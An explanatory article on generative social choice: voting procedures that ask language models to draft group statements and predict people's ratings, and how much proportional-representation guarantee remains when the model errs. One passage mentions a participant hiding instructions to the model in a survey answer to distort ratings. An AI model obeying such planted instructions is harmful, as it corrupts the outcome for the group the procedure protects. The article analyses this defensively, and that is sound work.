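# What formal guarantees survive when social choice mechanisms call fallible language models

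## Voting procedures that put questions to a language model

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences into a joint decision, usually by choosing from a short list of candidates. Since 2023, researchers have extended it to decisions that have no preset list of options, such as writing a few statements that together represent what a population thinks about abortion law. The new procedures use a large language model to write the options, to predict how each person would rate them, or both. Their designers prove that the outcome treats groups fairly, but most of these proofs assume that the model answers correctly, and language models often don't. How much of the fairness remains when the model answers incorrectly depends on the procedure and the kind of error.

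### Participants, options, rules and axioms

In a social choice problem, each participant has preferences over a set of options and reports them on a ballot, as a ranking, a rating or a simple approval. The complete set of ballots is a profile, and a rule is a function that gives an outcome for every profile. There are a great many possible rules. Even with only two voters and two options, the counting formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* yields 81 if ties are allowed.

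To choose among voting rules, theorists write down axioms, which are requirements a rule must meet for every possible profile. Anonymity, for example, requires that the outcome stay the same when people swap ballots. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that accepts every profile, treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds to changes of vote in the right direction.

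An axiom guarantees a property in every case, which an experimental finding cannot do. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, make this point about the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts group statements for people who disagree. Its developers found that minority opinions influence the winning statement on average across their experiments, but this doesn't guarantee a minority any influence in a particular deliberation.

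The most important axioms for the new procedures concern proportional representation. Suppose ten residents of a town want two statements to represent their views on a disused rail yard, and would rate four possible statements from 0 (very poor) to 6 (exceptional) as follows.

| Statement | Persons 1–5 | Persons 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| The site should become a park | 6 each | 0 each |
| The site should become a park with a café | 5 each | 0 each |
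| The site should become homes | 0 each | 4 each |
| The town should use the site well | 1 each | 1 each |

A rule that adds up the ratings gives the four statements 30, 25, 20 and 10 points. Both park statements win and half the town is unrepresented, which violates proportional representation. Ten people share two statements, so any five people who agree on a statement have a claim to one. Persons 6–10 all rate the homes statement at 4, so the slate (the set of chosen statements) should contain one park statement and the homes statement. If only three residents wanted homes, they would have no such claim. Balanced justified representation, the main axiom for slates, formalizes this idea.

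A simple rule achieves it in the example. The rule chooses a statement and a group of five people so that the group's lowest rating of that statement is as high as possible. It adds the statement to the slate, sets those five people aside, and repeats with the rest. The park statement is added first, with a lowest rating of 6, and the homes statement second, with a lowest rating of 4.

### Why open-ended questions need a model

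The table makes the problem look easier than it is, because somebody has already written the four statements and everybody has rated them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), the paper that started this line of work, describes two obstacles in real open-ended decisions. The first is that nobody lists the options in advance. Voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. An intermediate arrangement could not win, however many people would have liked it, because it was not on the ballot.

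The other obstacle is that the survey has no ratings for options created after people filled it in. A procedure that generates new statements needs to know what hundreds of people think of each draft, and asking all of them every time is impractical. A language model offers a way around both obstacles. It can write a statement that no participant thought of, and it can predict how a person would rate that statement from what they have written about the topic.

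In proofs, theorists treat the model as an oracle, a component that the procedure can query but not inspect. Computer scientists who study algorithms with fallible advice do the same. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) treats the predictor simply as a function, so a neural network or a decision tree works equally well if its error is low.

The procedures put two kinds of question to the oracle. A discriminative query, which Fish and colleagues write as DISC(*i*, α), asks for person *i*'s rating of statement α. A generative query asks for a new option. Their version, GEN(*S*, *r*), takes a group *S* and a number *r* and returns, out of all possible statements, the one whose *r*-th highest rating within the group is greatest. A larger *r* requires broader agreement. When *r* equals the size of the group, GEN returns the statement that leaves the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible.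 When *r* is 1, it returns the statement with the highest rating from any single member. If the town's four statements were the only possible ones, GEN for persons 6–10 with *r* = 5 would return the homes statement.

Other papers define the queries differently, and the definition determines which answers count as wrong. In *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel with the same main title as the earlier paper, the generative query must return the statement, within a length limit, that the most members of a group rate at or above a given level. For Chooi and colleagues, it returns only a random draw from a fixed source, such as a model's outputs for one prompt. Their discriminative queries return which of two statements a person prefers, or which statement in a set the person likes least. A random draw is much easier for a language model to provide than the best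 of all possible statements, since anything the model returns is a valid draw. But fairness then becomes relative to the source, and Chooi and colleagues accept that participants have to find that source broadly acceptable.

### Proving for an oracle, then testing the model

Fish and colleagues call language models and social choice theory an "odd couple" because the theory relies on rigorous proofs, and almost nobody can prove anything about a language model. They first prove that the procedure satisfies the axiom, assuming a perfect oracle answers its queries. Then they implement the queries with calls to a real model and measure how closely it approximates the oracle.

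The proof does not depend on any particular model, so it stays valid if a better model replaces the current one. The approach also breaks a hard question into easier ones. Checking whether a model can predict one person's rating of one statement is much easier than checking directly whether five statements fairly represent a country. Boehmer and colleagues said at a machine-learning conference in July 2025 that trusting the queries is enough to trust the whole process.

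The tests so far don't quite measure what the theorem assumes. Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to rate five statements about abortion on a scale from 0 to 6. They hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predict it from the person's other answers. The predictions missed by 0.93 points on average. This is a respectable result, but the theorem assumes no error for any person or statement, including statements the model has just written. An average error of 0.93 could also include some misses of four or five points. Boehmer and colleagues say that the original guarantees "break down" when the answers are not optimal.

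In the town example, a single wrong prediction can change the outcome. Suppose the oracle predicts 39 of the 40 ratings correctly, but predicts that person 10 rates the homes statement at 0 instead of 4. The rule still picks the park statement first. Among the remaining five people, the lowest predicted rating is now 0 for the homes statement and 1 for "the town should use the site well", so the rule picks that empty statement second. These five people end up with a statement they rate at 1, although they all rate the homes statement at 4. The average error over the 40 predictions is only 0.1 points, far lower than GPT-4o's.

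### Four kinds of error

What can still be proved depends on the assumptions made about the model's errors. The most common assumption in this field is a bounded worst-case error, meaning that every prediction lies within a fixed distance of the truth and nothing else is known about it. Boehmer and colleagues call this distance β. If β is one point in the town example, the predicted ratings by persons 6–10 can fall no lower than 3 for the homes statement and rise no higher than 2 for the empty statement, so the homes statement keeps its place. The park with a café might overtake the plain park, in which case persons 1–5 would each lose one point. The bound on the error therefore also limits the damage it can do. However, nobody can establish such a bound for a real model, and Boehmer and colleagues concede that GPT-4o comes with no guarantee on its answers.

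*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of algorithms that use fallible predictions, describes a model of random error in which each prediction is independently correct with at least some fixed probability and can be anything otherwise. Repeating a question helps when errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 says that if jurors err independently and are each right with the same probability, above one half, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any single juror, and that its probability of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If an oracle is right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of three independent answers is right about 78 percent of the time.

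Language models are poor jurors because their errors are not independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, so they tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. Both results come from forecasting events, so the exact figures may not hold for predicting people's ratings.

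Systematic errors like this harm representation most when the model repeats them across many people. If the model underrates the homes statement for all of persons 6–10, perhaps because people like them write less online, asking again returns the same mistake, and the mistake harms a group that the axiom is meant to protect. Systematic errors can also affect generated statements. When Chooi and colleagues simulated an all-conservative electorate and had a GPT model write common-ground statements on abortion, three of their four ways of prompting it did worse than picking an existing statement at random.

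Finally, someone may cause errors on purpose, for instance a participant who hides instructions to the model in a survey answer. In the town example, an attacker need only change one rating to 0, and it can be any of the five that persons 6–10 give the homes statement. A single random error among the forty ratings would usually fall elsewhere, but an attacker can target one of these five, so a low average error does not protect against attack.

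### Guarantees with and without conditions

The survey by Zhao and colleagues also supplies vocabulary for comparing guarantees across these cases. It measures an algorithm by the ratio of its cost to the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge. Consistency is the bound on this ratio when the prediction is exactly right, and robustness is the bound that holds however wrong the prediction is. *On Dynamic Graph Algorithms with Predictions* (2023) explicitly includes adversarial predictions under robustness, so a robust guarantee also covers an attacker who controls the predictor. An intermediate guarantee, called smoothness, degrades gradually, with the ratio bounded by a non-decreasing function of the prediction error.

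The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how long the season will last. With no forecast, the best fixed rule never costs more than twice the optimum. With a forecast, the skier first picks a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is for 100 days or more, the skier buys on day 100λ, and otherwise waits until day 100/λ. This rule costs at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the forecast is right (its consistency) and at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum however wrong the forecast is (its robustness). At λ = ½ these bounds are 1.5 and 3, compared with 2 for the best fixed rule without a forecast. In a season of at least 100 days, a forecast that is ten days off raises the bound from 1.5 to 1.7, and one that is 75 days off raises it to its maximum of 3.

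None of these properties implies another. A bound that grows smoothly with the error but never levels off gives no robustness. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) describes brittle algorithms, which are robust but not smooth. Their only reliable guarantee is the robustness bound, which is at best what an algorithm without predictions would achieve. The first theorem of Fish and colleagues is weaker still, since it gives a guarantee at zero error but no robustness bound.

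These ideas need some adapting before they apply to voting. A rule that aims at low total cost can be judged by the ratio of its cost to the lowest possible cost, and social choice theorists call the worst case of this ratio distortion. Representation axioms either hold or fail, so a graded guarantee requires relaxing the axiom itself, for example by protecting only somewhat larger groups. Free text adds another difficulty because it has no standard measure of error. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no consistency or robustness guarantee extends to a language model's output without a new formal model and a new proof. Work on generative social choice usually avoids the difficulty with free text by judging a statement only by the ratings people would give it.

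Two kinds of theorem are called "guarantees" and are easy to confuse. One kind is conditional, stating that if the oracle is accurate to a given degree, the outcome is fair to a given degree. A recent example is *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which studies chatbots that consult simulated people before answering a contentious question. The paper proves that a handful of well-chosen simulations can approximately represent a large population, and that the approximation depends on the gap between the simulations and the people they stand for. Its experiments had no ratings from real people, so they measured representation of the simulated population and could not measure that gap.

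An unconditional theorem holds whatever the oracle returns, but it usually guarantees less. Suppose the model in the town example writes the statements and the ten residents rate them themselves. The rule then uses true ratings, so every group of five gets the representation it is entitled to from the available statements, with no assumption about the model. The theorem still holds if the model never writes the homes statement, but persons 6–10 then get "the town should use the site well".

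## Representative slates when every answer is correct

Fish and colleagues designed a procedure that always returns a representative slate if the model answers every query correctly. "Representative" here means the slate satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR). The axiom applies to *n* people who share a slate of *k* statements, and it assumes each person has a rating for every possible statement, including those nobody has written yet.

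### Balanced justified representation

A slate satisfies BJR if there is some way to assign each person to one of its statements, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), that gives no group a justified complaint. A group has a justified complaint if there is a statement α and a rating level θ for which all of the following hold:

- The group contains at least *n*/*k* people.
- Every member rates α at θ or higher.
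- Every member rates their own assigned statement below θ.

In the rail-yard example, *n*/*k* is five. People 6–10 all rate the homes statement at 4 and both park statements at 0. If the slate consists of the two park statements, these five people have a justified complaint at θ = 4 under every assignment of people to statements.

BJR is weaker than it may look, because a group can complain only if all of its members are below θ. Larger groups are better protected, since any *n*/*k* of their members also count as a group. Suppose 50 of 100 people rate some statement at 6, and the slate has five places. At most 19 of the 50 can then get a statement they rate below 6, because 20 of them could complain.

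Fish and colleagues show that it can be impossible to drop θ and forbid every outcome in which a large enough group would all prefer another statement. In one example, person 1 rates statements A, B and C at 2, 0 and 1, person 2 rates them at 1, 2 and 0, and person 3 rates them at 0, 1 and 2. Another three people have the same circular preferences over three other statements. Any slate of three statements leaves one of the trios with at most one statement it cares about. If that statement is A, persons 2 and 3 both prefer B, and two people out of six are enough to deserve one of three statements. BJR allows this outcome if person 2 is assigned to A, because person 3 rates B at only 1, so θ can be no higher than 1, and person 2 already has a statement at that level.

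BJR is "balanced" because it requires an equal number of people per statement. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who share an opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side would give everybody something they like, but a reader would think the two opinions were equally common. If the slate has room for ten statements of that length, BJR gives nine-tenths of the space to the majority's opinion.

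Under BJR, each person's representation also depends on a single statement. Older axioms such as extended justified representation add up a person's ratings over the whole slate, which can favor vague statements. Suppose a slate of two statements must represent two people. Each person has a specific statement that they rate at 3 and the other rates at 0, and both rate two vague statements at 2. The older axiom selects the vague pair because each person's ratings total 4, compared with 3 for the specific pair. BJR selects the specific pair because it gives each person a statement they rate at 3.

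This choice can leave a large group underrepresented. In another of Fish and colleagues' examples, three of six people like the same two statements, and the other three each like only a statement of their own. BJR permits a slate of four statements with only one for the group of three, so half the population gets a quarter of the slate. That statement can even be a version that only two of the three like. The third person then likes nothing on the slate, but one person is too few to object, because an objection needs a group of at least *n*/*k* = 1.5 people.

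### Process 1

Fish and colleagues' basic procedure, which they call Process 1, is the rule from the rail-yard example with queries in place of known ratings:

1. Start with an empty slate and with everybody unassigned.
2. Ask the generative query GEN(*S*, *n*/*k*), where *S* is the set of unassigned people. It returns the statement whose *n*/*k*-th highest rating in *S* is greatest. Add this statement to the slate.
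3. Ask the discriminative query for each unassigned person's rating of the new statement. Assign the *n*/*k* people with the highest ratings to it.
4. Set those people aside and go back to step 2, until the slate has *k* statements.

If *k* does not divide *n*, the group sizes differ by one, so ten people and three statements give groups of four, three and three. For 100 people and five statements, the process needs only 5 generative queries and 300 discriminative ones.

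Suppose nine households share a courtyard and want three statements about its use. To keep the example small, assume only four statements are possible.

| Statement | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow vegetables | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build a play area | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant wildflowers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Keep it tidy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

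Here *n*/*k* is three, so the process compares third-highest ratings. In the first round these are 5 for vegetables, 4 for the play area, 3 for wildflowers and 1 for tidiness. The process adds the vegetables statement and assigns households 1, 2 and 3 to it. Only two of the remaining six households want the play area, so its third-highest rating falls to 0. Wildflowers now has the highest third-highest rating, 3, so the process adds that statement and assigns households 6, 7 and 8 to it. Households 4, 5 and 9 are left, and the only statement that all three rate above 0 is "keep it tidy".

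Households 4 and 5 have reason to be disappointed. They got a statement they rate at 1, although together with household 3 they form a group large enough to deserve the play area, which all three rate at 4. The slate still satisfies BJR because household 3 has a statement it rates at 5. If the play area replaced "keep it tidy", households 4 and 5 would rise from 1 to 4, household 9 would fall from 1 to 0, and the slate would still satisfy BJR. BJR therefore excludes some bad slates but doesn't identify the best one.

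### Why the process satisfies BJR

The proof shows where the model has to be right. For simplicity, let *n* be a multiple of *k*. Each round then assigns *n*/*k* people, so the assignment is balanced whatever the model answers.

Suppose a group of at least *n*/*k* people all rate some statement α at θ or higher. The process eventually assigns everybody, so there is a first round in which it assigns a member of this group. At the start of that round, the whole group is still unassigned. It follows by counting alone that α's *n*/*k*-th highest rating among unassigned people is at least θ.

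A correct answer to the generative query is the statement with the greatest *n*/*k*-th highest rating. Since α was one of the possible statements, the new statement's *n*/*k*-th highest rating is at least as high as α's. So at least *n*/*k* unassigned people rate the new statement at θ or higher.

The last step relies on the discriminative answers being correct. The process assigns the new statement to the *n*/*k* people with the highest ratings for it. If those ratings are correct, each of these people rates the statement at θ or higher. One of them belongs to the group, so the group has no justified complaint. The argument works for any group, any α and any θ, so the slate satisfies BJR.

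The guarantee depends mainly on the generative query. The statement α in a complaint can be one that nobody has ever written, and the proof requires the query to have found something at least as good. This makes the guarantee stronger than the usual ones in voting theory, which cover only a list of existing candidates, but it is also hard for a language model to meet. The discriminative queries are less demanding because the process uses them only to rank people by how much they like one statement. A model that overrated that statement by one point for everybody would produce the same ranking.

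### How many people fit in one query

The first generative query in Process 1 covers all *n* people, so the model has to read something about each of them. But language models can process only a limited amount of text at once (the context window). Fish and colleagues therefore asked whether a procedure could still guarantee BJR if each generative query covered at most *t* people and all answers were correct.

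Correct answers do not guarantee a representative slate when each query can cover at most *t* people and *t* is small. Take 1,200 people and a slate of five statements, so that a group of 240 people deserves a statement, and let *t* be 192. Suppose everybody approves of one popular statement, and for every set of up to 192 people there is an unpopular statement that exactly those people approve of. The unpopular statement for the people in a query is then a correct answer, because they all give it the highest possible rating. The model may therefore never return the popular statement, a problem Fish and colleagues call overshadowing. Five unpopular statements satisfy at most 960 people. The other people, at least 240 of them, all approve of the popular statement, so they have a justified complaint.

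The number 192 comes from the general formula (*n*/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*). At or below this size, no number of queries is enough. Even unlimited discriminative queries don't help, because the procedure can only ask about statements it has seen. The result holds even for plain justified representation, which drops the balance requirement.

Queries that cover *n*/*k* people are enough in principle. The best statement for the best-served 240 people is the best statement for some set of 240, so a procedure could try every such set and compare the results. But there are more than 10^259 ways to choose 240 people from 1,200, which is too many to try in practice.

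A cleverer search can't avoid the problem in general. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query covers at most *n*/8 people, no procedure can guarantee BJR with fewer than (2/*k*)·e^(*n*/(12*k*)) generative queries. For 1,200 people and five statements, this is about 190 million queries of up to 150 people each. The overshadowing result is stronger here, because 150 is less than 192 and so no number of queries would be enough. The exponential bound adds to that result only for slates of seven or more statements.

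A larger example, with 2,400 people and a slate of ten statements, shows how the proof works. Here a group of 240 people deserves a statement, and a query can cover 300 people. Each person is randomly given one of five colors, and everybody with the same color approves of a popular statement for that color. As before, there are also unpopular statements, now one for every set of 120 people. A query of 300 people contains about 60 of each color. The popular statement for a color beats the unpopular ones only if more than 120 people in the query have that color, which is twice the expected number and has a probability of at most e^(−20), or about two in a billion. With fewer than 97 million queries, there is therefore some coloring for which no query returns a popular statement. The slate then contains ten unpopular statements, which satisfy at most 1,200 people. At least 1,200 people remain,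 spread over five colors, so at least 240 of them share a color and have a justified complaint.

### Sampling when opinions have structure

These examples are contrived, as Fish and colleagues say, because they need a separate statement for every possible set of people, including sets with nothing in common. Real opinions have more structure, and the VC dimension, a concept from machine learning theory, measures how much.

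The VC dimension *d* is the size of the largest set of possible participants in which statements can single out every subset. A statement singles out a subset if everyone in the subset rates it at or above some level and everyone else in the set rates it below that level. Suppose opinions lie on a line from left to right, and people rate a statement lower the further it is from their own position. For two people with different positions, some statement can single out either one, both or neither. With three people, no statement can single out the two at the ends, because the person in the middle always rates it at least as high as one of them does. The VC dimension is therefore 2. If opinions vary along three dimensions, say social, fiscal and religious, it is 4. Even without any assumption about opinions, the number of possible texts limits *d* to about 20 per word, or about 1,000 for a 50-word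 statement.

If *d* is finite, the generative query can work from a random sample. In each round, Process 2 draws a new sample from the whole population, keeps the sampled people who are still unassigned, and runs the generative query on them alone. It then runs the discriminative query on every unassigned person, as Process 1 does.

The process also leaves a margin for sampling error. With a slate of five, a group needs 20 percent of the population to deserve a statement. Process 2 searches for the best statement for a group that makes up 19 percent of the sample, and assigns 18 percent of the population to it. Suppose the support for every statement, at every rating level, differs by at most one percentage point between sample and population. A group of 20 percent then makes up at least 19 percent of the sample, so the search includes its favorite statement. The statement returned has at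 least 18 percent support at the same rating level in the population, so everyone assigned to it is well served. After five rounds, 10 percent of people are unassigned, which is less than the 20 percent a group needs to deserve a statement. The slate therefore satisfies BJR exactly.

The VC dimension *d* matters because the one-point margin must hold for all possible statements at once. A random sample estimates the support for any one statement well, but the generative query searches through all of them. If the statements could vary without limit, the query would find one that happens to be popular only in the sample. A low *d* prevents this with high probability.

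The sample size must be of order *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/δ)), where δ is the probability that the process goes wrong because of the sample. The formula does not include the total population, so a country needs no larger sample than a city. The fourth power of *k* arises because the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*². Doubling the slate cuts the margin to a quarter, and since halving a sampling error takes four times as many people, the sample must be about sixteen times as large.

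These samples are very large. With five statements, three-dimensional opinions and a failure probability of one in a million, the formula gives a sample of about 12,000 people. The version in the proof multiplies this by 16 and by a constant *C* whose value Fish and colleagues do not give. Even if *C* were 1, the sample would be about 194,000 people, and the process would use sampling only in populations of at least about twice that size. The theorem does not cover much smaller samples, though they may work well.

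Some of this overhead may be unavoidable. In *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, Kehne (2026) studied elections with a fixed list of *m* candidates, where the rule uses only the ballots of randomly chosen voters. Kehne's best rule needs a sample of order *k*⁴·log(*m*/δ), apart from smaller factors, and in some elections any rule needs at least order *k*³ even for plain justified representation. This lower bound doesn't carry over directly to Process 2, which also predicts the ratings of everyone outside the sample. Kehne also shows that no sample is large enough to reliably protect every group larger than *n*/(*k* + 1), a slightly stricter requirement. A rule that relies on sampling can therefore reliably protect only groups somewhat larger than the smallest ones it could protect with every ballot.

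Kraiczy and colleagues also work from a random sample, but they assume instead that each person and each response can be represented as a list of *d* numbers, and that a person's rating of a response is the inner product of the two lists. A random sample that grows only with the logarithm of the population then gives everybody approximate representation, and if *d* is small the sample need not grow at all. Their guarantee allows some slack in both the size of a group and the rating it can claim, whereas the guarantee for Process 2 allows none.

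Process 2 relies on several assumptions besides correct answers. The sample has to be random, which a survey of volunteers is not. Setting the sample size also requires an upper limit for *d*. Fish and colleagues argue that *d* is probably modest, since a high value would require statements that please people at both extremes and nobody in between, but this is a plausibility argument, not a measurement. The failure probability δ covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, not the chance that the model answers incorrectly.

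### Longer context windows

When Fish and colleagues wrote about the size limit, they had in mind GPT-4o's context window of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a maximum of 922,000 input tokens for that model. Anthropic lists windows of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's *Long context* guide lists 1 million or more for many Gemini models.

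Participants in Fish and colleagues' abortion survey wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each. At roughly four tokens for every three words, GPT-6 Astra could take in responses from about 500 people who wrote 1,324 words each, or about 5,500 who wrote 124. A typical survey or citizens' assembly therefore fits into one query, and Process 1 can run as written. The limit still applies to a national consultation. With a million participants and five statements, the overshadowing result rules out any procedure whose queries cover 160,000 people or fewer. The 12,000-person sample given by the formula for Process 2 would not fit either, even if everyone wrote only 124 words.

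A model can also answer incorrectly even when all the text fits in its window. The generative query requires the model to combine what hundreds of people wrote and find a statement that enough of them would support, and models have been much worse at this kind of task than at finding a single fact. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, models averaged above 80 on basic retrieval but 57.72 on tasks that combine information from across the text. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested questions that require counting or comparing across documents. One open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, fell from 92.6 percent accuracy with 32,000 tokens to 59.6 percent with 200,000.

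Combining some of the data before the model receives it helps. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), models that read the full records answered at most 43.1 percent of 174 questions correctly. On a larger set, a Qwen model that received exact totals instead answered 93 percent correctly. These tests date from January to July 2026, and the newest models may do better.

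Fish and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with only 100 participants. Summaries of everyone's answers fit into GPT-4o's context window, but the model was better at writing a statement for a suitable group than at identifying which people could agree on one. They used a clustering algorithm to pick groups of 5, 10 or 20 people with similar views, had GPT-4o write a statement for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings. With 100 people and five statements, *n*/*k* is 20, so queries about groups of 20 are just large enough for BJR if they include the right 20 people. The proof for Process 1 does not cover the clustering algorithm's choice of people.

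## Representative slates when answers are wrong by a bounded amount

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) points out that Fish and colleagues' method assumes a model's response maximizes the objective in its prompt. Boehmer and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their procedure allows any answer to be wrong within fixed limits, and they prove how much fairness remains for any given limits.

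### Slates with a word budget

The new procedure also works when the slate has a budget *B*, usually a number of words, instead of a fixed number of statements *k*. Each statement α has a cost *c*(α), usually its length, and each person controls an equal share of the budget, *B*/*n*. With 100 people and 200 words, each person controls two words, so a ten-word statement needs five supporters and a 40-word statement needs 20. In general, a statement needs *c*(α)·*n*/*B* supporters, rounded up.

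The fairness axiom, cBJR (c for cost), replaces *n*/*k* in BJR with this number, both as the minimum size of a group that can complain and as the maximum number of people who can be assigned to a statement. If every statement costs 1, cBJR is essentially BJR with *k* = *B*.

Variable lengths also ease a weakness of BJR, which can give half the population only a quarter of the slate if they all like the same two statements. Under a word budget, that group can claim one longer statement that combines both. Boehmer and colleagues prove that cBJR implies extended justified representation, the older axiom that adds up ratings, if people always rate a combined statement at least as highly as its two parts together.

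### The four error parameters

Ratings run from 1 to *r*. The discriminative query is β-accurate if its prediction is always within β points of the person's true rating.

The generative query GEN(*S*, ℓ, *x*) asks for a statement of cost at most *x* that as many people in *S* as possible rate at ℓ or higher. Let sup(α, *S*, ℓ) be the number of people in *S* who rate α at ℓ or higher. The query is (γ, δ, μ)-accurate if the statement α that it returns always satisfies

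sup(α, *S*, ℓ − δ) ≥ γ · sup(α′, *S*, ℓ)

for every possible statement α′ that costs at most μ*x*, rounded up. So δ is the number of rating points by which the returned statement may fall short, γ is the fraction of the possible supporters that it must have, and μ is the fraction of the length limit that the competing statements may use. Perfect answers have β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1.

Suppose the query asks for a statement of up to 20 words at level 6, and the best statement of up to 10 words has 40 supporters at that level. If γ = 0.5, δ = 1 and μ = 0.5, the model's statement may use all 20 words and needs only 20 people to rate it at 5 or higher.

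The theorems hold even if the model underrates the same minority in every answer or an attacker chooses the errors, provided the errors stay within the limits. Repeating a question doesn't help against such errors. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) instead considers random errors, which it overcomes by asking more questions.

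The fairness axiom then needs two allowances of its own. A slate satisfies (*b*, *d*)-cBJR if, for some balanced assignment, there is no group *T*, statement α and level θ for which all of the following hold:

- *T* is at least *d* times as large as the group that α's length requires.
- Every member of *T* rates α at θ or higher.
- Every member of *T* rates their assigned statement below θ − *b*.

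The number *b* is the rating shortfall a group has to tolerate, and *d* is the factor by which a group must exceed the usual size. Exact cBJR is the case *b* = 0 and *d* = 1.

### How a small error can spoil the whole slate

Unlike Process 1, the new procedure sets an acceptance level and lowers it gradually:

1. Set the acceptance level ℓ to the highest rating, *r*, with everybody unassigned.
2. Go through the length limits from longest to shortest, skipping any that exceed the remaining budget. For each limit, ask the generative query for one or more candidate statements.
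3. Predict every unassigned person's rating of each candidate. Count the people with a predicted rating of ℓ or higher as its supporters, and pick the candidate with the most supporters.
4. If the supporters can pay for the statement, add it to the slate. Assign to it as many supporters as its length requires, starting with the highest predicted ratings, and try the same length limit again. Otherwise move to the next limit.
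5. After the last limit, lower ℓ by one and return to step 2.

Boehmer and colleagues analyze two versions. The fast version makes one generative query per length limit, at the acceptance level itself, and tries only limits that the combined budget shares of some whole number of people just cover. With perfect answers, it satisfies cBJR exactly. If the only error is that the model finds too few supporters, it still satisfies (0, 1/γ)-cBJR.

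Errors in the predicted ratings can ruin the fast version's slate, however small β is. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 7, and for each level there are several statements that everybody rates at exactly that level. Let every prediction be one point too low, except that none falls below 1. At acceptance level 7, the model returns a statement that everybody rates at 7, but the procedure rejects it because its predicted ratings are 6. At level 6, the query is for a statement that as many people as possible rate at 6 or higher. A statement that everybody rates at exactly 6 is a correct answer, but the procedure rejects it because its predicted ratings are 5. The same thing happens at every level down to 2. At level 1 the procedure accepts anything, so the slate can consist entirely of statements that everybody rates at 1, even though the model first returned one that everybody rates at 7.

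The version that makes more queries avoids this by querying at the acceptance level and at every level above it. When the acceptance level has dropped to 6, the procedure still asks for a statement that people rate at 7. The model returns one, the predicted rating is 6, and the procedure accepts it, so the one-point prediction error does no harm in this case.

This version also tries every length limit from *B* down to 1, because of μ. If μ = 0.8, the model might need a limit of 12 words to match the best ten-word statement, and the fast version may skip that limit. The repair therefore needs many generative queries. With 80 people, 160 words and seven rating levels, one pass through all levels and limits takes up to 560 queries in the fast version and up to 4,480 in this one.

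### The main theorem

The expensive version satisfies (2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR when discriminative queries are β-accurate and generative queries are (γ, δ, μ)-accurate. The procedure doesn't take any of these four numbers as input.

To see why, take a group *T* whose members all rate some statement α at θ or higher, and suppose *T* is 1/(γμ) times as large as α's length requires. Suppose also that all of *T* is still unassigned when the acceptance level is θ − β − δ and the length limit is *c*(α)/μ (ignoring rounding).

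Among its queries, the procedure now asks for a statement at level θ with length limit *c*(α)/μ. The model's answer is compared only with statements that use at most a fraction μ of that limit, which is *c*(α), so α is included. Since α has at least |*T*| supporters, at least γ|*T*| people rate the returned statement at θ − δ or higher. That is 1/μ times as many people as α requires, which is enough for a statement that uses the whole length limit. The predictions for these people are at most β too low, so all of those predictions are at or above the acceptance level, and the procedure adds a statement to the slate.

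The procedure can always add another statement at this length limit while no member of *T* has been assigned, and it continues as long as it can. It must therefore assign some member of *T* before the acceptance level falls below θ − β − δ. That person's predicted rating for their assigned statement is at least θ − β − δ. The prediction may be too high by up to β, so the true rating is at least θ − 2β − δ. This person has no complaint under the relaxed axiom, so neither does the group.

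The rating error β counts twice because the model can underrate the statement a group wants and overrate the statement it gets. The shortfall δ counts once because it arises only when the model writes a statement. The other two errors, γ and μ, multiply, so if both are 0.8, a group has to be about 1.56 times the usual size.

### What 100 people can count on

Suppose 100 people share a slate of five statements that each cost 1, so *B* = 5, and rate statements from 1 to 7. With perfect answers, 20 people who agree on a statement are enough to be entitled to one on the slate. If the model may miss half of the possible supporters (γ = 0.5) and the statement lengths cause no error, the theorem's guarantee covers only groups of 40 or more.

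Rating errors determine what such a group is guaranteed. If all its members rate some statement at 7, at least one member gets a statement which that member rates at the level in the last column.

| β | δ | 2β + δ | Rating that at least one member gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The guarantee is empty once 2β + δ reaches 6, because nobody can rate a statement below 1. Even with a perfect generative query (δ = 0), this happens at β = 3.

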